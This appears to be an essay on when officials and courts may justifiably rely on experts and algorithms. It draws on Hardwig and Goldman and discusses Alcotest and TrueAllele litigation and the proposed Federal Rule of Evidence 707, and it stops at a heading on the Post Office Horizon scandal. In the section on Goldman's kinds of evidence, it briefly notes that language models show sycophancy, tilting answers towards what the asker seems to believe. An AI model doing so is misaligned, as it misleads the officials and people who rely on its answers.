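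Judges have not applied the standard evenly. Beecher-Monas's *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process* (2000) argued that many of them ignored the science they were supposed to evaluate. Some courts also left juries to decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly. An amendment to Rule 702, in force since December 2023, requires judges to decide these questions before the jury hears the testimony. The party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Tortini's *The Recrudescence of Ferebee* (2026), a combative post on a law blog, complains about judges who still cite a permissive remark from a 1984 decision, even after the amendment.

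A proposed Rule 707 would apply similar requirements to some machine output that a party offers without an expert. Outside court, there is often nobody to apply such requirements. The German caseworker who receives a dialect report has no judge to decide whether it is good enough to consider and no opposing expert to point out its weaknesses.

### When it is rational not to think for oneself

Rehnquist's complaint raises a question that the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) had already taken up in *Epistemic Dependence*, which is how people can rationally believe the many things for which they have no evidence of their own. He answered that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a conclusion. The layperson can then be justified in believing the conclusion, even if he may be unable to carry out the expert's inquiry or understand its results.

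The expert's evidence is a first-order reason, which directly supports the conclusion, while the layperson has a second-order reason, which supports following the expert. Hardwig therefore holds that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. Someone who insisted on judging everything independently would end up with crude and poorly informed beliefs. Experts rely on other experts in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. A layperson may raise an objection, but he thinks only people with the expert's training can say whether it is a good one.

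He allows a layperson to refuse deference on personal grounds, for example because the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He also concedes that his account gives no guidance when the best experts disagree, which leaves the layperson to suspend belief or form one on non-rational grounds. A judge cannot postpone her ruling until the scientists agree, but if she cannot tell who is right, the law requires her to rule against the side with the burden of proof. This lets her rule without pretending to know, although it will regularly favour one side, which in the Bendectin litigation was the drug's maker.

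Hardwig also says that a chain of deference has to end with someone who has the evidence, which is a difficulty for some algorithms. If a psychologist has studied which answers predict repeated violence, an officer who relies on a simple score built from those answers is relying on somebody with reasons for it. With a large trained model, nobody may know why it gave a particular answer. But someone may have tested thousands of its answers and know how often they were right. The chain then ends with the tester, whose evidence is about the model's answers in general. An official can rely on the test results, but only with as much confidence as they justify, and only in cases like the ones tested.

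Brewer, in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), is more pessimistic about courts. He imagines that mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles has proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and that twelve non-mathematicians hear both camps and decide who is right. This would be an odd way to find out the truth, but courts do something similar whenever a jury chooses between scientists. Judges and juries fall back on credentials, reputation and demeanour. Brewer argues that without an understanding of the aims and methods of science, choosing on these grounds is "epistemically arbitrary", meaning that the chooser has no good reason to think it leads to the truth. He concludes that many verdicts that depend on scientific testimony also lack legal justification, because litigants are entitled to a decision that is not arbitrary in this sense, which he calls intellectual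 due process.

The Fermat example is more extreme than most real disputes, because the twelve people have only the arguments to judge by. In the Bendectin case, a layperson could learn that more than thirty studies had found no effect, and that the families' experts had prepared their reanalysis for the lawsuit. Both facts are relevant, though not conclusive. Whether they justify choosing one side's experts over the other's depends on how much weight evidence about experts deserves.

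### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, their interests and biases, and their track records. He argues, against Hardwig, that deference need not be blind, though he does not promise that a novice will always have enough evidence. Officials can try to use each kind of evidence to assess an algorithm.

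A novice can rarely assess an expert's argument directly, but Goldman thinks she can learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other has none, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick and smooth replies are a weak sign of expertise, since coaching can produce them. They are an even weaker sign with language models, because a model can generate a fluent answer to any objection and an equally fluent case for the opposite side when asked. A risk score comes with no argument. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, notes that people can at least in principle ask one another for reasons, but that no such exchange is feasible with an inscrutable algorithm. The official can still use any statement that she can check for herself. If a model's output attributes a sentence to a statute, she can look it up, and she then has the statute as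 evidence and no longer needs to trust the model on that point.

Officials can still use appraisals and credentials to judge software, though in a changed form. A university that grants a degree has satisfied itself that the graduate knows the methods and basic facts of a field. Goldman adds that if an expert has proved her ability, people she trains probably share some of it. An independent evaluation can do for software what an examination does for an interpreter, provided that officials can read it. But passing an examination is weaker evidence of a program's other abilities than of a person's. Someone who passes a medical examination in English can usually also take a history from a nervous patient, because these abilities tend to go together in people, but a program may do the first very well and the second badly. A new version of a program also does not inherit its predecessor's results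 in the way that a student learns from a teacher, since an update can improve average performance and still introduce new errors.

A program's developers and sellers have financial interests, even though the program itself has none. To show how funding can matter, Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to pay for trials of their more promising drugs, so the difference does not prove dishonesty, but it is a reason to ask who paid for a program's accuracy test and whether the seller could withhold a bad result. Language models add a bias towards what the person asking seems to believe. Ian Bell's philosophy thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), lists this sycophancy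 among the things that affect whether people are justified in relying on them. An investigator who asks a model whether the evidence shows that a suspect lied may get a different answer from the one a colleague gets by asking what the evidence shows.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice who cannot judge an expert's answers today could not have judged last year's answers when they were given, but Goldman points out that some answers become easy to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true must know something that other people do not. Likewise, the owner of a broken air conditioner can see whether it runs after the repair.

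This kind of evidence is easier to collect for an algorithm than for a human expert. Goldman points out that a juror cannot go and investigate a witness's past performance. A laboratory can run a program on ten thousand old cases in an afternoon and repeat the test after every update, but only if somebody knows the right answers. Anyone can check an eclipse prediction on the predicted date, but an asylum office may never learn where an applicant grew up. A record of forecasts must also account for what officials did in response to them. An official who asks for a track record should therefore ask who established the right answers, and how.

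So a tested record remains the best evidence, along with whatever can be learned about the interests of the people who built and tested the system. Independent appraisal is still useful if it covers the version and the task at hand. Fluent argument should count for almost nothing unless its claims can be checked. The last kind of evidence is agreement, and its value depends on its source.

### Two advisers who each err one time in twenty

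An official who doubts one model can easily consult a second, but their agreement is no added evidence if the second would give the same answer whether or not the first was right. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but even a thousand of them agreeing with him gives no further reason to think he is right.

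Suppose two advisers answer the same 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong on 500, or 5 percent. If their errors are independent, the second adviser is wrong on 5 percent of the first one's 500 mistakes, so both are wrong on 25 questions. If they share four out of five errors, perhaps because both learned from the same faulty source, both are wrong on 400.

| Out of 10,000 questions | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
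|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,400 |
| They disagree | 950 | 200 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 400 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 0.28% | 4.1% |

If two advisers make independent errors, their agreement reduces the risk of a mistake from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent. If they share most of their errors, the risk falls only to about 4 percent, which is hardly better than asking one adviser. Advisers who share errors also agree more often, in 98 percent of cases instead of 90.5 percent, so an official who took frequent agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the less reliable pair.

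Goldman makes the same point with Bayes' rule, which states how far evidence should change a belief. Call the hypothesis H and the advisers X and Y. The odds in favour of H should be multiplied by this ratio when both advisers assert it:

[P(X says H | H) ÷ P(X says H | not H)] × [P(Y says H | X says H, and H) ÷ P(Y says H | X says H, and not H)]

The vertical bar means "given that". If X errs 5 percent of the time in each direction, the first bracket is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. The second bracket, which measures what Y adds, is also 19 if Y's errors are independent, which gives 361 for the pair. If the two share four-fifths of their errors, the second bracket is about 1.24, and the pair's total is 23.5. The second bracket is exactly 1 if Y follows X blindly. It is also 1 if Y follows X only 80 percent of the time but is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right.

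The difference is largest when H is unlikely to begin with. If 1 document in 100 is forged and one adviser calls a document a forgery, the chance that it is forged rises to about 16 percent. A second, independent adviser who agrees would raise it to about 78 percent, but one who mostly shares the first adviser's errors would raise it only to 19 percent. An official who wrongly treated that second adviser as independent would think forgery probable when it was still quite unlikely.

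Asking the same model again is close to asking the guru's follower. A model from another company may be a better check, but two companies can train on much of the same text, use similar methods and correct their models against similar examples. Goldman doubts that a novice may assume even human experts are independent, because people in one field so often learn from the same third parties. An authority can measure how far two models share errors by testing both on cases with known answers and counting how many of the first model's mistakes the second repeats, since the second model's own accuracy doesn't show this.

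Goldman describes two ways a second expert's opinion can add to the first. The second expert may reach the answer without relying on the first at all, like a second eyewitness. Or she may examine the first expert's reasons, look for objections he missed, and agree only after answering them. A model that reviews another model's work can add something in this second way if it catches errors, but showing it the first answer may also lead it to repeat that answer. A different kind of source is usually safer, such as a bilingual person to check a doubtful machine translation. When two sources disagree, the official still does not know which is right, but she knows that the case needs more work.

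### Deferring to one authority or to a consensus

Once an official has good reason to think that a source knows more than she does, she has to decide what to do with her own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends preemption, the view that an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons on the question rather than be added to them. On the rival view, which Ian Bell describes as the total evidence view, the authority's judgement is one consideration among several.

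An invented example shows why preemption is attractive. An adviser is right 95 percent of the time and an official 70 percent, and their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, they disagree on 3,200. The adviser is right on 2,850 of these and the official on 350. The official will be right 95 percent of the time if she always follows the adviser, but only 82.5 percent if she overrides the adviser in a randomly chosen half of their disagreements.

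To do better than the adviser, an official must override more wrong answers than right ones. She may manage this if she has information the adviser lacks, for example that the dialect software analysed the wrong applicant's recording. A defender of preemption can accept an override in that case, because the mix-up is evidence about the source and not a rival opinion about where the applicant comes from. Preemption and the total evidence view differ on how to treat a caseworker's general impression that an applicant "sounds Syrian". Under preemption, she should drop the impression. Under the total evidence view, she should give it some weight, but only a little if her impressions are often wrong. Applying either view requires accuracy figures for both the official and the adviser, so an authority that has tested only the software cannot say which of them deserves deference.

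Ferreira defends following guidance one cannot scrutinise if it reliably leads to the right ends. A child who stays away from the stove because her parents told her to is as safe from burns as one who understands heat. He notes that courts do something similar when they adopt another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning, sometimes because they feel they lack the expertise. But on his account, someone who shuts a door on request, without knowing that the purpose was to stop a draught, may then open a window. An official who follows a score without knowing what it is meant to achieve can likewise defeat its purpose while doing exactly what she was told.

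In *The Consensus Rule*, the law professor Edward Cheng (2022) proposes building deference to scientists into the rules of evidence. Judges and juries would no longer evaluate the science themselves. They would determine what the relevant scientific community believes and treat that as fact. This answers Rehnquist's objection, because finding out what scientists think is closer to a court's ordinary work than judging whether they are right. On Bendectin, the court would have found a fairly clear answer in the published studies.

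The rule is less useful when scientists have not reached a consensus, and the Ninth Circuit complained of having to resolve such disputes. Somebody must also decide who belongs to the community. If only people who build risk scores count as experts on them, their approval is predictable. The followers Goldman describes also weaken a consensus, because it is strong evidence only if its members could have noticed an error that the others missed.

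Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, attacks deference more generally, citing evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. This is a good reason not to defer to people because of their titles. It is a weaker objection to deferring to an expert or a program with a tested record, because a test that compared their answers with those of novices would have shown if they did no better. *No Trespassing!*, a reply to Goldman, proposes giving up the problem of choosing between experts altogether. Officials cannot do that, because they have to decide the case in front of them.

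### Whether an AI system can be an expert

Whether a program can be an expert depends partly on how we define expertise. Hardwig ties it to sustained inquiry. Goldman requires a large stock of true beliefs and the skill to answer new questions. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* discusses some later definitions that require only that someone be able to help laypeople with what they want to know. If "someone" can include a machine, a sufficiently reliable program could meet these later definitions. It would still not meet Goldman's if it has no beliefs, however many correct answers it gives.

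The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues for widening the idea of an epistemic authority, a source that knows more than we do and to which we may defer. According to Ian Bell, Hauswald observes that people already defer to some things that have no beliefs or do not testify, and he would let AI systems count as authorities too. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues disagree. Their paper *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, so high accuracy is not enough. But it allows that a person and an AI system may together form a joint agent that is an expert, if the person has properly mastered the system.

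Ian Bell thinks that redefining words does little to settle when reliance is justified. He assumes that present systems have no mental states and so cannot testify in the usual sense, which requires an intention to communicate. He proposes treating a system as if it were a human witness for a particular question, while noting where the comparison fails. Goldman's five kinds of evidence suit this method. For example, an official can use a track record to assess software much as they would a human witness. But software does not fear punishment for perjury, so an official should give it no credit for that.

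The label matters to officials mainly because of what people may infer from it. Zagzebski's preemption applies to authorities, so if a ministry calls its software an authority, caseworkers may conclude that they should put their own judgement aside. They may do so even on questions that nobody tested the software on, or that no test could settle, such as how much risk justifies a guard on the house. And if Ferrario and colleagues are right that only a person and a system together can be an expert, the person has to know the system well. The German caseworkers who use the dialect software without proper training would not qualify.

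## Breath tests, DNA software and the proposed Rule 707

A police officer who gives a breath test usually knows little about the chemistry inside the machine, yet courts convict drivers on the number it prints. *Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial* (2006), by the philosopher Ernest Sosa, explains how such a number can deserve belief. On his account, a person can learn something from an instrument if it would not easily have given its reading unless the reading were true. A driver can know from the fuel gauge that her tank is half full because a float in the tank moves the needle, even if she has never heard of the float. In testimony, by contrast, a speaker asserts something and answers for it. Sosa thought the two were closer than they look, because a listener uses language rather like an instrument, to find out what a speaker thinks. Relying on instruments also involves testimony, since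 few drivers have tested their own fuel gauge and most depend on what manufacturers and mechanics tell them.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied similar reasoning to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). According to their view, computational reliabilism, a person may justifiably believe a program's result if the program reliably gives correct ones, even if nobody can follow the computation. They propose four indicators of reliability:

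- verification and validation, which check that the program does its calculations correctly and that its results match known facts
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result survives changes in the assumptions
- the history of the method's successes and failures
- the knowledge of the experts who build and assess such programs.

People can collect all four without seeing inside the program, which makes the theory attractive where opacity is unavoidable. But strict reliabilism requires only that the program is in fact reliable, so an officer's belief could be justified even if he had never seen any evidence about the machine. A court needs more, because it has to give the driver reasons for accepting the reading.

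A program can also be reliable in general but unreliable in a particular case. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out this difficulty in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Suppose a woman of 65 takes a breath test. Her test could be grouped with all tests on that model of machine, with tests on that machine since its last calibration, or with tests on women her age. The error rate may differ in each group, and reliabilism does not determine which rate applies to her. A court would sensibly prefer the narrowest group that differs in a way known to affect accuracy, but narrower groups contain fewer tests, and a small number of tests cannot establish that errors are rare.

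### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a program has given the right answer in all of n tests. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a perfect run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95 percent upper bound by asking which error rate would make that chance only 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

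| Tests, all without error | 3/n | Exact upper bound | Errors in 100,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | about 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | about 990 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0998% | about 100 |

The true error rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests do not show that it is. A program that errs one time in fifteen still has about a one in eight chance of giving thirty correct answers in a row. A single error in 300 tests raises the upper bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

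The calculation assumes that the test cases are like a random sample of the cases in which officials will use the program. If 3,000 tests include only 30 on the kind of case before the court, the bound for that kind is 10 percent, unless there is good reason to think the program does equally well on all kinds. The tests must also be independent. Running ten samples 300 times each gives 3,000 results but provides little evidence about an eleventh sample. Someone must know the right answers, the program must stay the same, and the tester must report every failure, since a laboratory that discards its failed tests can produce a perfect record for any program.

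### Breath tests in New Jersey and Massachusetts

The Alcotest 7110, a breath-test machine made by the German company Dräger, measures alcohol in two ways. It shines infrared light through the breath and measures how much the alcohol absorbs, and it uses a fuel cell in which alcohol produces an electric current. The driver gives at least two breaths, and the machine compares the results. It also tests vapour from a solution of known strength. Each session therefore includes a small validation test, which a risk score for a single person never includes.

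In *State v. Chun* (2008), the Supreme Court of New Jersey found this machine reliable enough for use in court, but imposed conditions. Two firms, one for the defence and one for Dräger, had reviewed its source code. The review had uncovered a fault that could produce a wrong final result when a driver gave a third breath, and the court ordered a correction. It also lowered the minimum breath from 1.5 to 1.2 litres for women over sixty, because many of them could not blow hard enough and the police might have treated this as a refusal to take the test.

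The machine also assumes that the ratio of alcohol in blood to alcohol in breath is 2,100 to 1 for everyone. The real ratio varies, but the court accepted the figure because it underestimates blood alcohol for most people. A government can defend an inaccurate instrument in this way only if it knows that the error favours the accused.

The court required prosecutors to produce the machine's calibration records, and ten years later those records came into question in *State v. Cassidy* (2018). The state had accused a police sergeant of calibrating machines without the required check of the test solution's temperature, using a separate thermometer of certified accuracy. The temperature matters because it affects how much alcohol is in the vapour. The state could not show that machines calibrated without this check were still reliable, so the court excluded their results. The sergeant's work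 had affected more than 20,000 people.

Massachusetts had a worse failure. In 2017 a trial judge found that a later model, the Alcotest 9510, was sound but that the state's Office of Alcohol Testing had lacked adequate written standards for calibrating it. It then emerged that the office had withheld hundreds of records of failed calibrations from the defence. In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the state's highest court found the misconduct egregious. It barred prosecutors from using results from machines calibrated between June 2011 and 18 April 2019, and made it easier for people to challenge earlier convictions or guilty pleas. The ruling affected some 27,000 defendants.

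These cases show a weakness in trusting a model because of its average accuracy. A calibration error can affect everyone tested on the same machine, so the machine's readings are not independent of one another. The court in *Hallinan* could not identify which drivers had wrong readings, because nobody can remeasure a person's blood alcohol years later. A blood sample taken at the time would have let a second laboratory check the result.

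The defence may also be unable to question the people who maintain a machine. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use a written certificate in place of a laboratory analyst's testimony. But it added that records of routine equipment maintenance might well fall outside the right to confront witnesses. The failures in Massachusetts were in records of this kind. An officer who relies on the machine therefore also has to trust the people who calibrate it, who can hide their mistakes.

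### DNA mixtures and secret source code

A breath-test machine can be checked against a solution of known strength. Software that analyses DNA mixtures is harder to test because its usual output, a likelihood ratio, has no independently known right value. When several people have touched an object, a laboratory may find their DNA mixed together, with some of it missing or too faint to read. The software calculates:

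P(DNA data | the suspect contributed) ÷ P(DNA data | an unrelated person contributed instead)

In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court considered a DNA program called TrueAllele. Prosecutors had accused John Wakefield of strangling a man with an amplifier cord. For the DNA on the cord, the program gave a ratio of 5.88 billion. Under the program's model, the data were 5.88 billion times more probable if Wakefield's DNA was in the mixture than if it was not. This does not mean that he was 5.88 billion times more likely to be guilty than innocent.

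No laboratory could establish a ratio of 5.88 billion by counting errors. If the model is right, the chance that an unrelated person gets a ratio of at least x is no more than 1/x. To confirm this limit for 5.88 billion by testing alone, a laboratory would need about three times as many independent comparisons, nearly 18 billion, without a false result. The ratio comes instead from assumptions about inheritance and about how the laboratory process distorts DNA. Testing can support these assumptions, but it cannot cover every possible mistake outside them. If a laboratory mislabels one sample in 10,000, a labeling error is far more likely than a one-in-billions coincidental match.

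The defence asked for TrueAllele's source code, which its maker, Cybergenetics, kept as a trade secret. The court upheld the trial judge's decision to admit the results without it, relying on validation studies, peer-reviewed articles and the program's acceptance by forensic scientists. Judge Jenny Rivera agreed only with the outcome. She was more troubled by the secrecy of the code and by the developer's part in validating the program.

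Wakefield also argued that he had a right to confront the program as his accuser. The court answered that the accuser was Mark Perlin, who had created TrueAllele and testified at the trial. A lower appeals court had described the program as a highly automated tool, but left open whether an artificial intelligence could someday count as the source of a statement. Treating TrueAllele as a tool meant the defence could question Perlin. He could explain the method and defend its assumptions, but he had not worked through the calculation himself and had a financial interest in the program's success.

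In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view of the source code. Corey Pickett faced a murder charge, and prosecutors wanted to use TrueAllele's analysis of DNA from a gun and a ski mask. Perlin estimated that reading the program's 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The court still ordered the prosecution to give the defence access to the code, with protections for the company's secrets, before the trial judge ruled on reliability. It cited errors found in two similar programs, STRmix and New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool.

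*Pickett* gives the better reason for inspecting code, because a test may never trigger a rare fault. If a fault affects one mixture in 1,000, a laboratory that tests 300 random mixtures has about a 74 percent chance of missing it. A programmer reading the code may find the fault by looking for unusual conditions that change how the software behaves. But reading code cannot show that a correctly programmed model describes real DNA accurately, so a court that orders access still needs the validation studies the court in *Wakefield* relied on.

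Those studies must also resemble the case. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed programs of this kind and considered them reliable for mixtures of three people, if the person who contributed least had provided at least 20 percent of the intact DNA and the sample was large enough. It wanted more evidence for more complex mixtures. In 2021 a draft review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology concluded that there was not enough public data for outsiders to assess how reliably laboratories interpret DNA mixtures. Court approval of a program therefore does not settle whether it works on a very small sample containing DNA from five people.

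### Testing a source that nobody can cross-examine

Andrea Roth, an American law professor, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that evidence law had focused too much on the flaws of human witnesses. Judges worry that a person may lie, misremember, speak ambiguously or fail to see properly. A machine cannot lie in that sense, but its designers can build it to give false results, and bad programming, bad input or poor maintenance can cause errors. It can also present results misleadingly. Roth argues that when a jury has to believe a machine's claim, the machine's credibility matters whether or not it has a mind.

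Roth proposes different safeguards for different machines. Some, such as design standards, operating rules and independent software testing, would come before any trial. The opposing party could also get pretrial access to the machine and its earlier outputs. A judge could require evidence of reliability before admitting a machine's conclusion, and the opponent could attack the machine's credibility by showing that it gave inconsistent results. For some purposes, Roth would consider requiring other evidence to corroborate the machine's conclusion, or letting a defendant question the people responsible for the machine.

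Access to a working copy of the software may be the closest substitute for cross-examination. A defence expert can change one assumption in a DNA program and see whether the likelihood ratio falls from billions to hundreds, much as a lawyer asks a witness whether she would say the same if the light had been worse. The expert can also test mixtures from known people to see whether the program falsely includes anyone. Such tests may reveal more than questioning a programmer. But if the company's licence limits who may run the program or forbids publishing the results, outsiders cannot build the record of testing that a judge needs.

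Roth discusses the 2016 prosecution of Oral Nicholas Hillary in New York, in which one DNA program, TrueAllele, gave an inconclusive result and another, STRmix, implicated Hillary. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and Hillary was acquitted. If the prosecution had run only one program, the jury might not have learned how much the result depended on the choice of software, though the disagreement does not show which program was right.

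### The published text of Rule 707

An expert presented TrueAllele's results in court, so judges could apply the existing rules for expert witnesses. The law is less clear when a party offers a machine's conclusion through someone who only operated it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) explained why the committee, which Furman chairs, wanted a new federal rule for this situation. A program may contain hidden errors, and nobody can cross-examine a machine to find them. A party might also avoid the reliability test for experts by not calling one.

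The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) published its draft of Rule 707 in August. The rule would cover "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met the reliability requirements of Rule 702, the rule on expert witnesses. In its explanatory note, the committee writes that it will usually be necessary to consider whether the training data represent the population involved in the case and whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances. Both questions address the objection that a process that is reliable in general may not be reliable in the case at hand.

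The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", which the note describes as instruments people rely on in everyday life. Its examples are a mercury thermometer, an electronic scale and a battery-operated digital thermometer. Furman said the exemption would prevent needless disputes over devices that courts can presume reliable. This presumption is much narrower than the one English courts have applied to computers. The committee left judges to decide which other devices qualify.

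An Alcotest would be a difficult case for the exemption. It is a scientific instrument that an officer with little technical knowledge can operate, but few people would call it simple. Even a simple device can be essential to a complicated one, as the missing thermometer check in New Jersey showed. The exemption makes sense for a kitchen scale because people can easily compare it with another scale. A driver usually cannot compare one breath test with another before the alcohol has left her blood. It would have been better to base the exemption on how easily someone can check a reading than on how simple the device looks.

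The committee considered another wording, which would have exempted machines that are accessible to the public and whose reliability the public knows. Members rejected it because they did not want public opinion to determine the scope of the rule and thought the standard too vague, according to Furman's (2025) second *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, dated December. Familiarity would also have been a poor guide to reliability, since people use many programs every day without learning whether the answers were right.

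### Objections from both sides of the courtroom

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *May 7, 2026 Meeting* (2026). Many critics thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. The American Association for Justice (AAJ, 2026), which represents trial lawyers, pointed to electronic timecards in overtime disputes and to the logs that show who changed a patient's medical record. Parties routinely use such records without an expert. WLF (2026), a legal foundation, looked up "machine" in dictionaries and found the definitions of little help.

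Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, thought courts would sensibly apply the rule only to machine output that resembles human thinking. AAJ doubted they would do so consistently. The distinction is hard to draw even for the examples in AAJ's letter. A timecard system might record when an employee arrived or infer her working hours from her computer activity, and a lawyer might present either output as an ordinary business record.

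National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes another concern, that technical experts would cost too much for poorer litigants. A rule that requires proof of reliability can protect a poor defendant against a prosecutor's software, but it can also stop a worker from using software to show that her employer underpaid her. The article also reports the opposite complaint, that the rule is too narrow because it applies only when a party acknowledges that its evidence came from a machine.

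The Justice Department opposed the proposal, and its representative cast the only vote against publishing the draft, with eight in favor. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the department later argued in a 13-page letter that existing rules already deal with such evidence, and predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". Some civil and criminal lawyers replied that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value. If they are right, the existing rules may be adequate but judges may not be applying them.

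Roth suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions". This would better separate a camera's recording from a program's conclusion that two faces match, and it would direct the judge to what the other party needs to challenge. Some cases would remain unclear, since a breath test can be called a measurement or a conclusion about someone's blood. According to Law360, many people considered the exemption for simple instruments vague and unnecessary, and the committee's leaders were also open to dropping it.

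### The 2026 redraft and the return of the expert

The committee revised the proposal in May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It does not apply to facts that a judge may accept without proof because nobody can reasonably dispute them. A party would have to give the other side reasonable notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The judge could accept other proof only "in exceptional circumstances".

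This requirement resolves a disagreement among commenters. Some wanted an expert in every case. Others thought that unbiased validation tests could be enough, and that AI might one day validate itself. The committee made a small concession to the second view, acknowledging in its note that convincing tests and objective studies showing a low error rate might establish reliability without an expert.

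The note treats systems that nobody can explain similarly. Judges should in most cases find that a party has not shown such a system to be reliable. A party can overcome this presumption by having an expert describe the training and by showing a low error rate through validation studies. The December version did not say that an expert must give this description. A follower of Durán and Formanek would object to the presumption, because good tests can justify relying on a program whose workings nobody understands.

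The presumption still makes sense at trial if the tests are few or unlike the case. An expert can tell the judge which cases the developers left out, whether a later update changed the program, and what the error rate means for the person concerned. Validation figures cover only the questions that their compiler thought of. But the person who knows a program best may be the one who sells it, as *Wakefield* shows, and an expert who only repeats the company's figures adds little.

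The revised note partly deals with this problem. It asks judges to consider whether independent organisations have evaluated the system, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether those organisations and the opposing party can get access to the system, for example through research licenses. The committee, like Roth, would also let an opponent challenge a result by pointing to the system's earlier inconsistencies. These conditions matter most when a company controls both the program and the evidence about its accuracy.

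Under the redraft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to persuade the judge that the output is admissible, but could then present it to the jury without that expert. The note recognises that jurors would find it harder to judge the evidence without cross-examination. It suggests telling them that machines make errors and that they should not assume an output is reliable just because it came from a machine. Jurors could not learn from such a warning how often the particular system errs, so the opposing party would still need the test results and someone able to explain them.

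### Where ordinary software ends

The redraft replaced the argument about machines with one about artificial intelligence. It defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A large model that recognises faces fits this definition, but a short spreadsheet formula that predicts an employee's lost earnings might fit too. It is less clear whether TrueAllele makes a prediction when it calculates a likelihood ratio, or whether an Alcotest does when it converts breath alcohol into blood alcohol. A definition based on the technology can therefore cover harmless calculations while excluding outputs that could lead to a prison sentence.

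The committee delayed publishing the redraft for comment so that technology experts and lawyers could first examine the text and help decide whether a rule was needed. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* also listed the need for a rule as a topic for the meeting. At panels in Boston on 15 October 2026, speakers struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Companies now put machine learning into everyday programs, so a party may not know whether it has used AI or ordinary software.

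The difficulty would be smaller if the rule depended on what a party asks the court to believe. A spreadsheet that adds invoices needs little scrutiny, because anyone can repeat the sum. If a program infers from those invoices that a company committed fraud, the judge should ask for evidence that such inferences are usually right, whether the program contains ten lines of code or billions of learned parameters. Judges would still have to decide borderline cases, but they already do so when they distinguish an ordinary witness's observations from an expert's opinion.

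Even a well-drafted Rule 707 would not cover many officials who rely on algorithms. The Federal Rules of Evidence largely do not apply to decisions about bail, search warrants or sentences, and they do not bind state courts, which hear most drink-driving cases. A federal judge might exclude from trial a face match that police had already used to get an arrest warrant. But states often copy federal evidence rules, so Rule 707 could influence how their courts treat breath tests.

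Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the proposal amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI. The committee that oversees changes to the federal rules next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*. For now, a party can sometimes introduce a program's conclusion through the person who ran it. Under the existing rule on authenticity, the party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the process produces an accurate result, and a judge who wants stronger proof must rely on another rule.

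## The Post Office Horizon system and the presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales require even less than the American rule on authenticity does. Since 2000 they have presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. That year the Post Office, a state-owned company that ran its own prosecutions, began taking people to court over shortfalls recorded by a new computer accounting system called Horizon. Most of them were sub-postmasters, who ran local branches under contract, often from a village shop. Neither the defendants nor the judges and juries who convicted them could inspect Horizon.

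### How a software fault became missing cash

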